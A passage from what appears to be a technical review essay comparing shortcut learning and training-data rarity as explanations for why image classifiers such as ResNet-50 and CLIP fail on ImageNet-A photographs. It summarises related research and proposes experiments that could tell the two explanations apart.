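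This explanation can also be circular. Geirhos and colleagues list ImageNet-A among the tests that can expose shortcuts. If a rule counts as a shortcut because it fails on ImageNet-A, then it is true by definition that classifiers fail there because of shortcuts. To explain the failures, researchers need separate evidence of which cue the classifier used.

### Four premises

The explanation rests on four claims:

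1. Spurious cues predict the labels in the training pictures.
2. Training favours these cues, even when the picture contains better evidence.
3. The trained classifier therefore depends on them.
4. Hard photographs lack the usual cues or contain ones that go with another class.

The experiments on individual cues support the first claim well and the third in part, while the fourth rests mainly on examples. The second claim is that something is wrong with how networks learn. Without it, any good learner might make the same errors.

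### An ideal observer makes these errors too

Suppose that cows and camels are equally common. The background agrees with the class in 95% of pictures (grass for cows, sand for camels), and the visible shape identifies the class in 85%. Within each class, the two cues are independent. A picture now shows the shape of a cow on sand. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{cow}) = \frac{0.85\times0.05}{0.85\times0.05+0.15\times0.95} = \frac{0.0425}{0.185} \approx 0.23$$

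The best answer in such cases is "camel", which is right 77% of the time. The ideal observer always goes by the background, whatever the shape, and scores 95%, while going by shape alone would score 85%.

Filtering the pictures the way Hendrycks and colleagues did leaves only those that the ideal observer gets wrong, all of which have misleading backgrounds. The ideal observer scores zero on this set, and somebody who goes by shape scores 85%. These scores resemble those on ImageNet-A, where a standard network scored 2% and people about 90%. Yet no rule based on these two cues could have done better than the ideal observer on the original pictures, so even total failure on a filtered set doesn't prove that anything went wrong in training.

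This result depends on how reliable shape is, though, and the photographs in ImageNet-A are clear to people. If shape identified the class 99% of the time, the same calculation would give the cow a probability of 84%, and the ideal observer would follow the shape. It would do so whenever shape was more than 95% reliable, because the background is 95% reliable. The ideal-observer defence therefore works only if the network can't extract the shape that reliably, which may well be true of a small object in a shrunken picture.

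If a network relied on a cue more than the cue's predictive value warrants, that would be evidence of a defect. Researchers have looked for this overreliance mostly in artificial data, where they know how predictive each cue is.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a cue's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that cue allows. In their example of telling white swans from bears, a simple rule based on colour works in most cases but fails on polar bears, while a more complex rule based on shape could be almost perfect.

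One experiment used pictures made by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs between pictures had no effect on the networks' answers, while shuffling the digits made them random. One of the networks scored 95.4% when trained on the cars and trucks alone, so the photographs weren't too hard to learn.

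That result is consistent with an ideal observer, because a perfect cue makes any other unnecessary. A second experiment provides better evidence of a defect. The data had one simple cue that was right 95% of the time and several complex cues that were each always right. Small networks relied only on the simple cue and scored about 95% on new data. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple cue, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. An ideal learner would have used the complex cues from the start.

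The usual training loss may be part of the reason. Each picture changes the network's scores in proportion to the probability the network gives to wrong answers. Once a simple cue has raised the right answer's probability from 50% to 99%, the picture has a fiftieth of its earlier effect and does little to teach the network a second cue. The 5% of exceptions should still have a large effect, but the networks seem to have memorised most of them, since they reached 98% to almost 100% accuracy on the training data.

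It is unclear how far this carries over to photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such experiments use partly artificial data because there is no general definition of a feature. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), researchers have also defined simple features in different ways: as coarse patterns, as features that are easy to read out of an untrained network, and as features with a short description. It is also not obvious that shape is more complex than texture, because networks in the earlier experiments on texture bias learned to classify by shape about as easily as by texture when the labels required it.

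### Feature availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how often the cue indicates the right class. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue and use it. They define shortcut bias as

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

Reliance is how closely the answers follow the shortcut cue minus how closely they follow the core cue, measured over a grid of combinations of the two. In the cow and camel example, the ideal observer relies entirely on the background, so a network that did the same would have zero bias.

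In experiments on artificial data, the core cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut cue was right no more often. Scaling up the shortcut cue's contribution to the input made it more available. With enough scaling, networks relied on it more than on the core cue, even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers and was small in networks without non-linear functions.

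Their theory covers very wide networks with a single hidden layer. Such a network is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core cue when

$$a_s\,\mu_s > a_c\,\mu_c$$

where $a$ is a cue's availability and $\mu$ is a number that rises with its predictivity. For cues that are right 85% and 90% of the time, $\mu$ is 1.04 and 1.28. The worse cue therefore wins once it is about 24% more available. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the difference appears only in a ninth-order term. It predicts which cue the network favours but says little about how strongly.

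Hermann and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape indicated the class. When the shapes were equally predictive, the network relied more on the larger one. With a size ratio of four, it did so even when the larger shape was less predictive. This bias is relevant to ImageNet-A because many of the objects are small and their surroundings fill most of the frame.

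A test on photographs used Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird indicated the class 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how reliably the background indicated it. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds with conflicting backgrounds fell much further than it would have for an ideal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy.

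This is the closest these experiments come to showing over-reliance in photographs. But the ideal classifier in the comparison is given the bird's type, whereas the network has to learn to recognise birds from a limited number of pictures. Some of the excess may therefore arise because birds are hard to learn rather than because training overvalues backgrounds. A cue's availability and predictiveness are also hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a cue's measured availability was higher when the cue was more predictive.

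### Geometric and statistical skews

A network may use a spurious cue even when the core features are easy to use and sufficient to classify every example correctly. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identifies two mechanisms that could cause this, with proofs for linear classifiers and experiments that include neural networks.

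The first mechanism is called a geometric skew. A classifier that uses only shape needs larger weights as the number of training examples grows, probably because a larger set contains harder examples. Suppose most cows are on grass and most camels on sand, with a few exceptions. The classifier can use the background for the majority and give shape only enough weight to separate the exceptions. This takes smaller weights overall than using shape alone, and gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, tends towards the solution with the smallest weights.

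Let $r$ be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all examples. If the background is coded as $+1$ or $-1$, its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ satisfies

$$1-2\sqrt{r}\ \le\ w_{\text{sp}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{r}-1$$

If $r$ is 1/16, the background's weight is at least 0.5. Reversing the background then moves the score by at least 1, which is the classifier's entire margin on its hardest training examples. If the exceptions need almost as much weight as the full set, $r$ is close to 1 and the background's weight is close to zero.

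To test this, the team split the digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and added a two-valued "background" to each picture. When they reversed the correlation between background and class at test time, accuracy was lower the stronger that correlation had been in training. In a similar test with small photographs, a coloured line was correlated with the class only during training, and a ResNet's accuracy dropped by at least about 10 points at test time.

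The second mechanism, a statistical skew, arises during training. At first, all examples have about the same effect on the weights. If the background matches the class in a share $p$ of the examples, the weight on the background grows in proportion to $2p-1$. When $p$ is 95%, it grows 90% as fast as the weight on a perfect cue. Later updates could remove this weight, but they are small because the errors are small by then. The background's relative influence shrinks only as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time.

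Most training sets have both skews, so the team designed an experiment to isolate the second. They made two copies of every picture, one with the spurious cue matching the class and one with the cue opposing it. They duplicated the matching pictures until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change where the examples lie, so the set still had no geometric skew. Networks trained on this unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue, for both digits and small photographs.

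These results make the second premise credible because they show that ordinary training can make a classifier rely on a spurious cue it doesn't need. They don't show how large the effect is in a network trained on ImageNet. The geometric mechanism also depends on exceptions to the cue being rare, not just on the cue itself.

### Frequency shortcuts in ImageNet models

Some shortcuts are hard to see in a photograph. A picture can be described mathematically as a sum of waves, from coarse ones that vary slowly across the frame to fine ones that carry small details. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these waves that is enough for a network to recognise a class. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for such sets in four networks trained on ImageNet.

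Their search ran in six rounds and kept 60% of the remaining frequencies each time, which left about 5%. For each class, it picked the set on which the network had the lowest loss. The team then removed all other frequencies from the test pictures and counted how many of that class the network still recognised. The table gives the number of classes, out of 1,000, above three levels of recognition:

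| Network | Over 10% recognised | Over 50% recognised | Over 90% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 3 |

(CCT is a compact transformer that also uses convolutions.) Strong frequency shortcuts are therefore uncommon, although a longer search might have found more.

ResNet-18 recognised more than 90% of the filtered pictures in only one class, "window screen", where it recognised 94% of them and 66% of the originals. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies mainly on the frequencies that the filter keeps. However, the measure counts only pictures that show window screens. Removing 95% of the frequencies can leave a regular pattern of stripes, and a network that labelled any such pattern "window screen" would also score well.

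Accuracy was higher for classes with shortcuts than for the others on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on ImageNet-v2, on pictures with added noise, blur or fog, and on pictures with small adversarial changes. It was lower for those classes on ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons, paintings, toys and similar renditions. Wang and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts, which mostly correspond to textures, improve accuracy when the new pictures keep the texture and reduce it when they don't.

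CCT, which had the most frequency shortcuts, scored 57.7% on the noisy and blurred pictures, compared with 48.9% for ResNet-50, although the two are about equally accurate on ordinary pictures. The comparison between classes is weaker evidence that shortcuts help, because a class with a distinctive texture, such as zebra, may be easy for other reasons.

By Geirhos and colleagues' definition, a rule isn't a shortcut for new pictures if it still works on them. So a network's reliance on a few frequencies doesn't by itself predict failure on ImageNet-A. The frequency study didn't test ImageNet-A, whose photographs are unedited and keep their natural textures, so these frequencies might help with some of them and cause errors on others.

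### Do remedies help on ImageNet-A?

If easy cues cause the errors, training that disrupts those cues should reduce them. Hendrycks and colleagues tried several training methods on ResNet-50, besides the pictures repainted in the style of artworks:

| Training method | What it does | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 2.17% |
| Adversarial training | Makes answers less sensitive to tiny pixel changes | 1.68% |
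| AugMix | Blends differently altered versions of a picture | 3.8% |
| Cutout | Hides a random region | 4.4% |
| MoEx | Swaps feature statistics between pictures | 5.5% |
| Mixup | Blends two pictures and their labels | 6.6% |
| CutMix | Pastes part of one picture into another and mixes the labels | 7.3% |

Most of the methods helped, as the shortcut explanation predicts, but only slightly. With CutMix, the network classified about 385 more of the 7,500 photographs correctly, closing 6% of the gap between the standard network and people. Replacing ResNet-50's blocks with Res2Net blocks raised accuracy to 14.59%, roughly twice CutMix's score, although this change doesn't target any particular cue.

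Even the small gains may have little to do with shortcuts. When ordinary accuracy rises slightly, accuracy on ImageNet-A usually rises at least eight times as much, so a rise of only about 0.6 points in ordinary accuracy would be enough to predict CutMix's result.

The small size of the gains isn't strong evidence against shortcuts either, because the methods disrupt cues only crudely. Adversarial training targets tiny patterns, not backgrounds, and it didn't eliminate simplicity bias in Shah and colleagues' artificial data. Cutout usually leaves most of the scenery visible. CutMix could even strengthen some spurious cues, because if the piece it pastes from a picture of a cow contains only grass, the mixed label still counts that piece toward "cow".

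### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

In reply, defenders of the shortcut explanation can also cite Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), who argue in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that most earlier work on remedies assumed a single shortcut, while real pictures contain many. ImageNet's volleyball class, for example, has both a background and a co-occurring object that could serve as shortcuts. The team tested remedies on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, a dataset whose spurious cues they controlled, and found that reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others.

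An ideal observer can behave in the same way. Suppose the example of cows and camels has a third cue, a companion object that indicates the right class 90% of the time, independently of the other cues. The best rule is then a majority vote among background, companion and shape. If a remedy randomises the backgrounds in training, they no longer predict the class. The companion is more reliable than the shape, so the best rule is now to follow the companion every time. The other two cues could previously outvote the companion, but now it decides every answer and the shape has no effect.

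A network trained this way would do better on cows in unusual places and worse on cows with unusual companions. On a test set with both kinds of picture, the two effects could largely cancel out. Shortcuts could therefore cause most of the errors even if the gain on ImageNet-A is small.

But this reply could excuse almost any disappointing result. *Peel, Don't Whack* notes that there was still no theory of when the effect occurs, so the reply doesn't predict which remedies will fail or by how much. Common tests of remedies don't help much because, as the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out, they mainly check whether a model avoids particular known shortcuts, not whether it uses meaningful features instead.

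Researchers could test whether networks replace one shortcut with another by measuring a network's reliance on several cues before and after a remedy for one of them. If they do, the network should rely more on the untreated cues, and the photographs it newly gets wrong should be those in which these cues are misleading. Li and colleagues propose a method, Last Layer Ensemble, for reducing several shortcuts at once. If shortcuts cause most of the errors on ImageNet-A, such a method should improve accuracy there much more than a remedy for a single cue.

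## Rarity in the training data as an explanation

The competing explanation is that classifiers fail on these photographs because their training data contained too few pictures like them. On this view, a network labels a lynx on a wooden bridge "park bench" because it was trained on almost no pictures of lynxes in such places. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly attribute some of the errors to "the long tail of scene configurations".

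### Four kinds of rarity

A class is rare if few training pictures show it. A subtype is an unusual form of a class, such as an albino alligator. A context, such as the inside of a storm drain, is rare if few training pictures of any class show it. A pairing is rare if an object and a context seldom appear together, even if each is common by itself.

Rare classes can explain little about ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet-A. ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, with over a thousand training pictures each on average, and Hendrycks and colleagues avoided rare classes such as snow leopard. An explanation based on rarity therefore has to rely on rare subtypes, contexts and pairings.

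The most numerous rare photographs are probably those that show two things seldom pictured together. Suppose that one training picture in 1,000 shows a lynx, one in 1,000 shows a wooden bridge, and the two are independent. A million pictures would then include about one that shows both. Lynxes probably avoid bridges, so the actual number could well be zero.

### Why a learner has to fit single examples

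In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) presents a theory of learning from long-tailed data, in which each class is a mixture of a few common subpopulations and many rare ones. One subpopulation might be birds of one species photographed in foliage. The learner can't predict reliably on a subpopulation until it has been trained on at least one example from that subpopulation.

Some subpopulations will contribute exactly one example to a training set of $n$ examples. That example may be an outlier, from a subpopulation so rare that it will hardly ever appear again. Or it may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of around $1/n$, and then fitting it will probably help with later examples. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a learning algorithm has to fit both kinds to do well, including some examples with wrong labels.

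Feldman's main result gives the cost of not doing so. If $k$ is the number of singletons that the trained model gets wrong, then

$$\text{error} \ \ge\ \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1\,E[k], \qquad \tau_1=\frac{E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The quantity $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once.

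Feldman considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guessed the labels of singletons would get 90% of them wrong and lose about 7 percentage points of accuracy (0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47).

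In this case, roughly 17% of new examples come from subpopulations that are missing from the training set. Even the best possible learner can only guess on these, so it gets about 15% of all new examples wrong. If someone filtered a test set to keep only the pictures this learner got wrong, they would all come from unseen subpopulations.

This explanation applies to ImageNet-A only if a learner can't generalise to a new subpopulation. That is plausible for some unfamiliar subtypes, but less so for unusual pairings of animal and setting. A lynx looks much the same on a bridge as in a forest, and people recognise it there the first time. Feldman notes that subpopulations need not match human categories, because they depend on how the learner represents the data. A lynx on a bridge could therefore be a separate subpopulation for ResNet-50 but not for a person. Rarity would then be only part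 of the explanation, along with whatever stopped the network from treating lynxes in the two settings alike.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear whether such theorems extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help with new combinations.

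### Testing the theory on ImageNet

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for single training pictures that decide the answer on particular test pictures. They define the influence of training picture $i$ on test picture $j$ as

$$\text{infl}(i,j)=P(j\text{ correct}\mid i\text{ in training})-P(j\text{ correct}\mid i\text{ left out})$$

A picture's memorization is its influence on itself, or how much worse the network classifies that picture when trained without it. Leaving out one picture at a time would take too many training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 ResNet-50s, each on a random 70% of ImageNet. For each picture, they compared the networks trained with it to the networks trained without it.

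About 32% of the training pictures had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorized pictures contributed slightly more to accuracy than average, even though some were outliers or mislabeled.

As a more specific test, Feldman and Zhang searched for influential training pictures. They paired training and test pictures from the same class, and kept the pairs in which the training picture had a memorization of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test picture. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test pictures (2.9% of the test set). Of these test pictures, 1,298 had only one influential training picture. Influences above 0.4 nearly always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which result from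 how people collected the data. But over 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking objects from different sets of photographs.

The 2.9% is the share of test pictures that have a helpful match in the training set, not an estimate of how many errors rarity causes. The method identifies a test picture only if some training picture influences it, so it misses pictures with no match, which are the most likely to end up in ImageNet-A.

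An experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes, comes closer to that situation. Feldman and Zhang removed all the training pictures that belonged to high-influence pairs and retrained the network. Accuracy on the matching test pictures fell from 72% to 45%, although overall accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. Losing one or two close relatives in the training set can therefore be enough to make a picture hard. (CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates, which probably enlarges the effect.)

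### Counting concepts in web-scale data

Rare classes matter more for CLIP because its training data come from the web, where some classes are far more common than others. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how often 4,029 concepts appear in training sets of 3 million to 400 million captioned pictures. The concepts were mostly class names from standard tests and nouns from test captions.

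The team reduced the words in captions to their dictionary forms and counted the captions that mentioned each concept. They also used an image-tagging model, RAM++, to find the pictures that showed it. Their main measure counts only the cases in which the concept appears in both the caption and the picture. In LAION-400M, a widely used set of about 400 million web pictures, 5% of captions had no concept in common with their picture, compared with 36% in YFCC-15M, a set from Flickr.

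Counts based on captions alone have other weaknesses. People use different words for the same thing, so *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) also counts synonyms, such as "ATM" for "cash machine". It then uses a language model to discard captions that use a word in another sense. People also leave out the obvious. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example that people are less likely to write "yellow banana" than "green banana". *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) notes more generally that caption counts measure how often people mention something, not how often they mention it when it is visible.

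This is a bigger problem for contexts and pairings than for classes. Someone who posts a photograph of a lynx on a bridge will probably write "lynx" but may well leave out the bridge. For single concepts, though, Udandarao and colleagues found the same trend whether they counted appearances in captions, in pictures or in both.

### What a tenfold increase implies

Across the CLIP models that Udandarao and colleagues tested, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency $f$:

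$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}f$$

A tenfold increase in frequency is therefore associated with a gain of $b$ percentage points in accuracy, whatever the starting frequency. Suppose $b$ is 10 and accuracy is 30% for a concept with 100 training pictures. Reaching 40% takes 900 more pictures, 50% another 9,000, and 60% another 90,000. Doubling the number of pictures adds only about 3 points.

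Making the whole dataset ten times larger would raise accuracy on every concept by the same 10 points. A concept a thousand times rarer than another would stay 30 points behind it, at least until the common one neared 100% and stopped improving. Over two-thirds of the concepts hardly appeared in the data, so on this trend many would remain hard. Collecting more pictures of just the rare concepts would close the gap with far less data.

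Udandarao and colleagues also built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. They ran 40 CLIP models on it, and accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. Among the larger models, this gap narrowed as ImageNet accuracy rose, with each extra point on ImageNet accompanied by about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

### Is frequency the cause?

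The calculation for a tenfold increase assumes that adding pictures of a concept would move it along the line. But the line only compares different concepts, and common concepts may be easier for other reasons. For example, the tropical kingbird, another concept in Let It Wag!, is rare on the web but also looks a lot like other kingbirds.

Udandarao and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that models do better on common concepts because the training data contain pictures very similar to the test pictures. They removed the 50 million most similar pictures from a set of 200 million, and the trend remained. The trend also appeared in models trained entirely on computer-generated pictures and captions, with a different mix of concepts.

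Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) raise a stronger objection in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*. They found that CLIP's accuracy on a class depends much less on the class's frequency than an ordinary label-trained classifier's accuracy does, and that this dependence weakens as the training data grow. One reason is that each batch of CLIP's training data contains only some of the classes, so the common classes don't always compete with the rare ones. When they trained an ordinary classifier with only a random subset of the classes as possible answers at each step, its bias towards common classes fell markedly. The training pictures were the same, so frequency alone can't determine how well a network learns a class.

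The best evidence that a concept's frequency in the training data affects accuracy comes from changing that frequency. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) first repeats the earlier finding, with ImageNet's classes sorted into 25 groups by how often LAION-400M's captions mention them. Some frequent classes still had low accuracy. The paper then describes a model trained with rare concepts sampled more often. With half as many training samples, this model performed better than a standard model on the rare classes and almost as well on the common ones.

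### Rare pairs of concepts

An object in an unusual place may be a common object in a common place, so counting single concepts misses what is rare about it. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two concepts appear together with how often they would by chance:

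$$\text{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

Suppose that 40,000 of 400 million captions mention a lynx and 4 million mention a bridge. About 400 captions would then mention both by chance. The PMI is zero if 400 do, and the logarithm of 1/100, or about −4.6, if only 4 do.

Qu and Xie used LAION-400M's captions to compute pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things appear together than chance would predict. They then used an image generator to make 200,000 pictures, each showing an object from an ImageNet class with something else. A CLIP model, ViT-B/32, was 14 percentage points less accurate on the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest. The gap was 13.4 points for the largest of the four CLIP models, so size helped little. But image generators also learn from web pictures and may draw unusual combinations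 badly, which could explain part of the gap.

In a second experiment, Qu and Xie pasted a small picture of another object onto ordinary ImageNet photographs, covering at most a tenth of each. Accuracy was 10 points lower when the original and pasted objects had the lowest PMI than when they had the highest. Fine-tuning on photographs edited this way reduced the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs, but made almost no difference on the generated pictures.

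These results fit both general explanations. By the definition of conditional probability, PMI is also

$$\log\frac{p(c_2\mid c_1)}{p(c_2)}$$

which is almost the logarithm of the factor by which a companion object multiplies the odds of a class. A low PMI therefore means that the pairing is rare and also that the companion is evidence against the correct class. A network might fail because it has had little training on the pair, or because it uses the companion as a spurious cue, and the gap would look the same. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) in fact uses PMI as a measure of how far CLIP has learned to associate objects with scenes.

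There is also evidence that CLIP handles new pairs fairly well. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on pictures whose combinations of objects never occurred in the training data. They accurately predicted its performance from the frequencies of the individual objects, and concluded that it can recombine objects it has learned separately. A model could do this and still lose some accuracy on unlikely pairs, so the two findings don't have to conflict.

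Guo and Wray (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, tested pairs of a verb and a noun, such as "cut onion", in kitchen videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint. When a model searched for videos matching a description, it scored 24.3 for pairs that occurred in its training data and 14.9 for pairs whose verb and noun occurred there only separately. It scored about the same, 15.0, for descriptions with a verb or noun that didn't occur there at all.

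For pairs that appeared in the training data, adding the pair's frequency to the frequencies of its two words improved predictions of performance. In the clearest of four comparisons, it raised the share of variation explained from 7% to 20%, and in the weakest from 1.2% to 2.5%. These frequencies therefore left most of the variation unexplained. Guo and Wray point out that they did not retrain the underlying model on different data, so they can't say that changing a pair's frequency would change what the model learns.

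### Experiments with extra data on ImageNet-A

None of these frequency studies used ImageNet-A, but other researchers have tested directly whether more or different training data help there. The first four rows below come from Hendrycks and colleagues. The last two come from *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*

| Network and training data | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
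|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50, Places365 first, then ImageNet | 1.56% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21K first, then ImageNet | 11.41% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on 80% of ImageNet-A | below 2% on the other 20% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 201 million pictures | 23.33% |
| The same, without the pictures closest to ImageNet-A | 22.99% |

ImageNet-21K has about 14 million pictures in 21,000 classes, roughly ten times as many pictures as ordinary ImageNet. Pretraining on it helped the network classify about 690 more of the 7,500 photographs correctly. The rarity explanation predicts a gain, since a larger collection contains more unusual subtypes and settings. But the extra classes include some common cues, such as bird feeders, so pretraining may also have weakened the network's reliance on them as shortcuts. Scores on ImageNet-A also climb so steeply with ordinary accuracy that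 a rise of about 1.2 points in ordinary accuracy would be enough to predict the result.

The gain also does not give a reliable rate of progress. At 9 points for each tenfold increase in training pictures, reaching 90% would take more than eight further tenfold increases, to over a thousand trillion pictures. Models trained on billions of pictures already score above 90%, though they also have better designs.

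Places365 is a large collection of labelled scenes, so pretraining on it should have made many contexts more familiar, but the network got about 46 fewer photographs right. This is only weak evidence against the idea that unfamiliar scenery alone makes the photographs hard. ResNet-50 scores so close to chance on ImageNet-A that a small benefit might not show, and the later training on ImageNet may have overwritten much of what the network had learned about scenes.

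Most surprisingly, the network still scored below 2% on 1,500 ImageNet-A photographs after fine-tuning on the other 6,000, an average of 30 per class. Its top five answers included the correct class less than 5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing among 200 classes. If a few shared weaknesses caused most of the errors, fine-tuning should have helped, as it did for Qu and Xie's pasted objects. A long tail of unusual photographs would explain the failure well, because training on some of them does little to improve accuracy on the others.

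The result could have other causes, however. Many different shortcuts would produce it just as many different rarities would. Hendrycks and colleagues also made the errors more varied than usual by capping how often each confusion could appear. And 30 pictures per class may be too few to change what a ResNet-50 has learned from over a thousand per class.

The CLIP experiment tests whether a network needs close matches in its training data. The researchers measured similarity with another CLIP model's features and removed every training picture that was closer to some ImageNet-A photograph than any ImageNet training picture was. This removed 138,852 pictures, or 0.07% of the set. Retraining without them lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A by 0.34 percentage points, or about 26 photographs. The same procedure for ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, removed 8.3 million pictures and lowered accuracy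 there from 50.2% to 44.8%.

CLIP's advantage over ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't come from training on near-copies of the photographs. This counts against the simplest version of the rarity explanation, in which a network must have trained on a picture very similar to the test picture. A weaker version remains possible, because the training set still had plenty of moderately similar pictures. For example, training on many pictures of lynxes in other unusual places might prepare a network to recognize a lynx on a bridge.

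### Rare by whose measure?

Almost every photograph is rare if described in enough detail, so it is easy to call one rare after a classifier has failed on it. If pictures varied in ten ways, with five possibilities for each, there would be 9.8 million combinations, several times the number of training pictures in ImageNet. Most ordinary test pictures would then show a combination with no exact match in training, yet ResNet-50 classifies about three-quarters of them correctly. An unusual feature in a misclassified photograph helps explain the failure only if the researcher chose the measure of rarity beforehand and also applied it to correctly classified photographs.

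A photograph's rarity can be measured by its similarity to the nearest training picture, which doesn't depend on whether the classifier was right. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* reports a strong correlation between this similarity and CLIP's accuracy, including on ImageNet-A. CLIP was less accurate on photographs without close neighbours in its training set, LAION-400M.

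The measure isn't fully independent of the classifier, since it uses the features of a similar model. If CLIP models represent a half-submerged alligator badly for some reason other than rarity, that could both make the photograph look isolated and cause the error. Human judgements of similarity would avoid this problem. ImageNet-X's labels for unusual subtypes come closest so far, but the annotators compared each picture with three prototypes rather than with the training set, so the labels don't measure how rare a subtype is in the data.

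## Experiments that separate shortcuts from rarity

An object in an unusual place is usually both rare and misleading, so an error on such a photograph fits either explanation. Suppose that a training set has 2,000 pictures of cows and camels:

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 950 | 50 |
| Camels | 50 | 950 |

A network trained on this set labels a new cow on sand "camel". Cows on sand are rare, appearing in only 50 of the 2,000 pictures. They also conflict with the usual cue, since 95% of the sand pictures show camels. To find out which fact causes the error, researchers have to change one while holding the other constant.

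### Two changes to the training set

One way to separate shortcuts from rarity is to cut every combination of animal and background to 50 pictures. Sand then appears with cows as often as with camels, so it no longer predicts the class, but the network still gets only 50 pictures of cows on sand. The other way is to use ten times as many pictures of every combination. The network then gets 500 pictures of cows on sand, but 95% of the sand pictures still show camels.

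| Training set | Cows on sand | Share of sand pictures showing camels | Accuracy on new cows on sand, if shortcuts are the cause | The same, if rarity is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell cut to 50 | 50 | 50% | Rises | Stays the same or falls |
| Every cell multiplied by ten | 500 | 95% | Changes little | Rises |

A rise in accuracy after the cut would be strong evidence for shortcuts, because the network has also lost 900 photos of cows on grass that could have taught it what cows look like. However, rarity could also explain the rise if it is defined by share of the training set. There are still 50 cows on sand, but they now make up 25% of the training set instead of 2.5%, so each has more influence on the weights.

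Multiplying the cells is a weaker test because it adds 9,000 cows in all, and a network that learns the shape of a cow better may stop relying on the background. Accuracy on cows on sand could therefore rise even if a shortcut had caused the original errors. Checking whether accuracy rises more for cows on sand than for cows on grass would be more informative.

### Cutting the groups to equal size

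Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, made the first change on two real datasets. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the network has to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training portraits show blond men. They mainly measured the highest error rate among the groups, where each group is a combination of class and cue.

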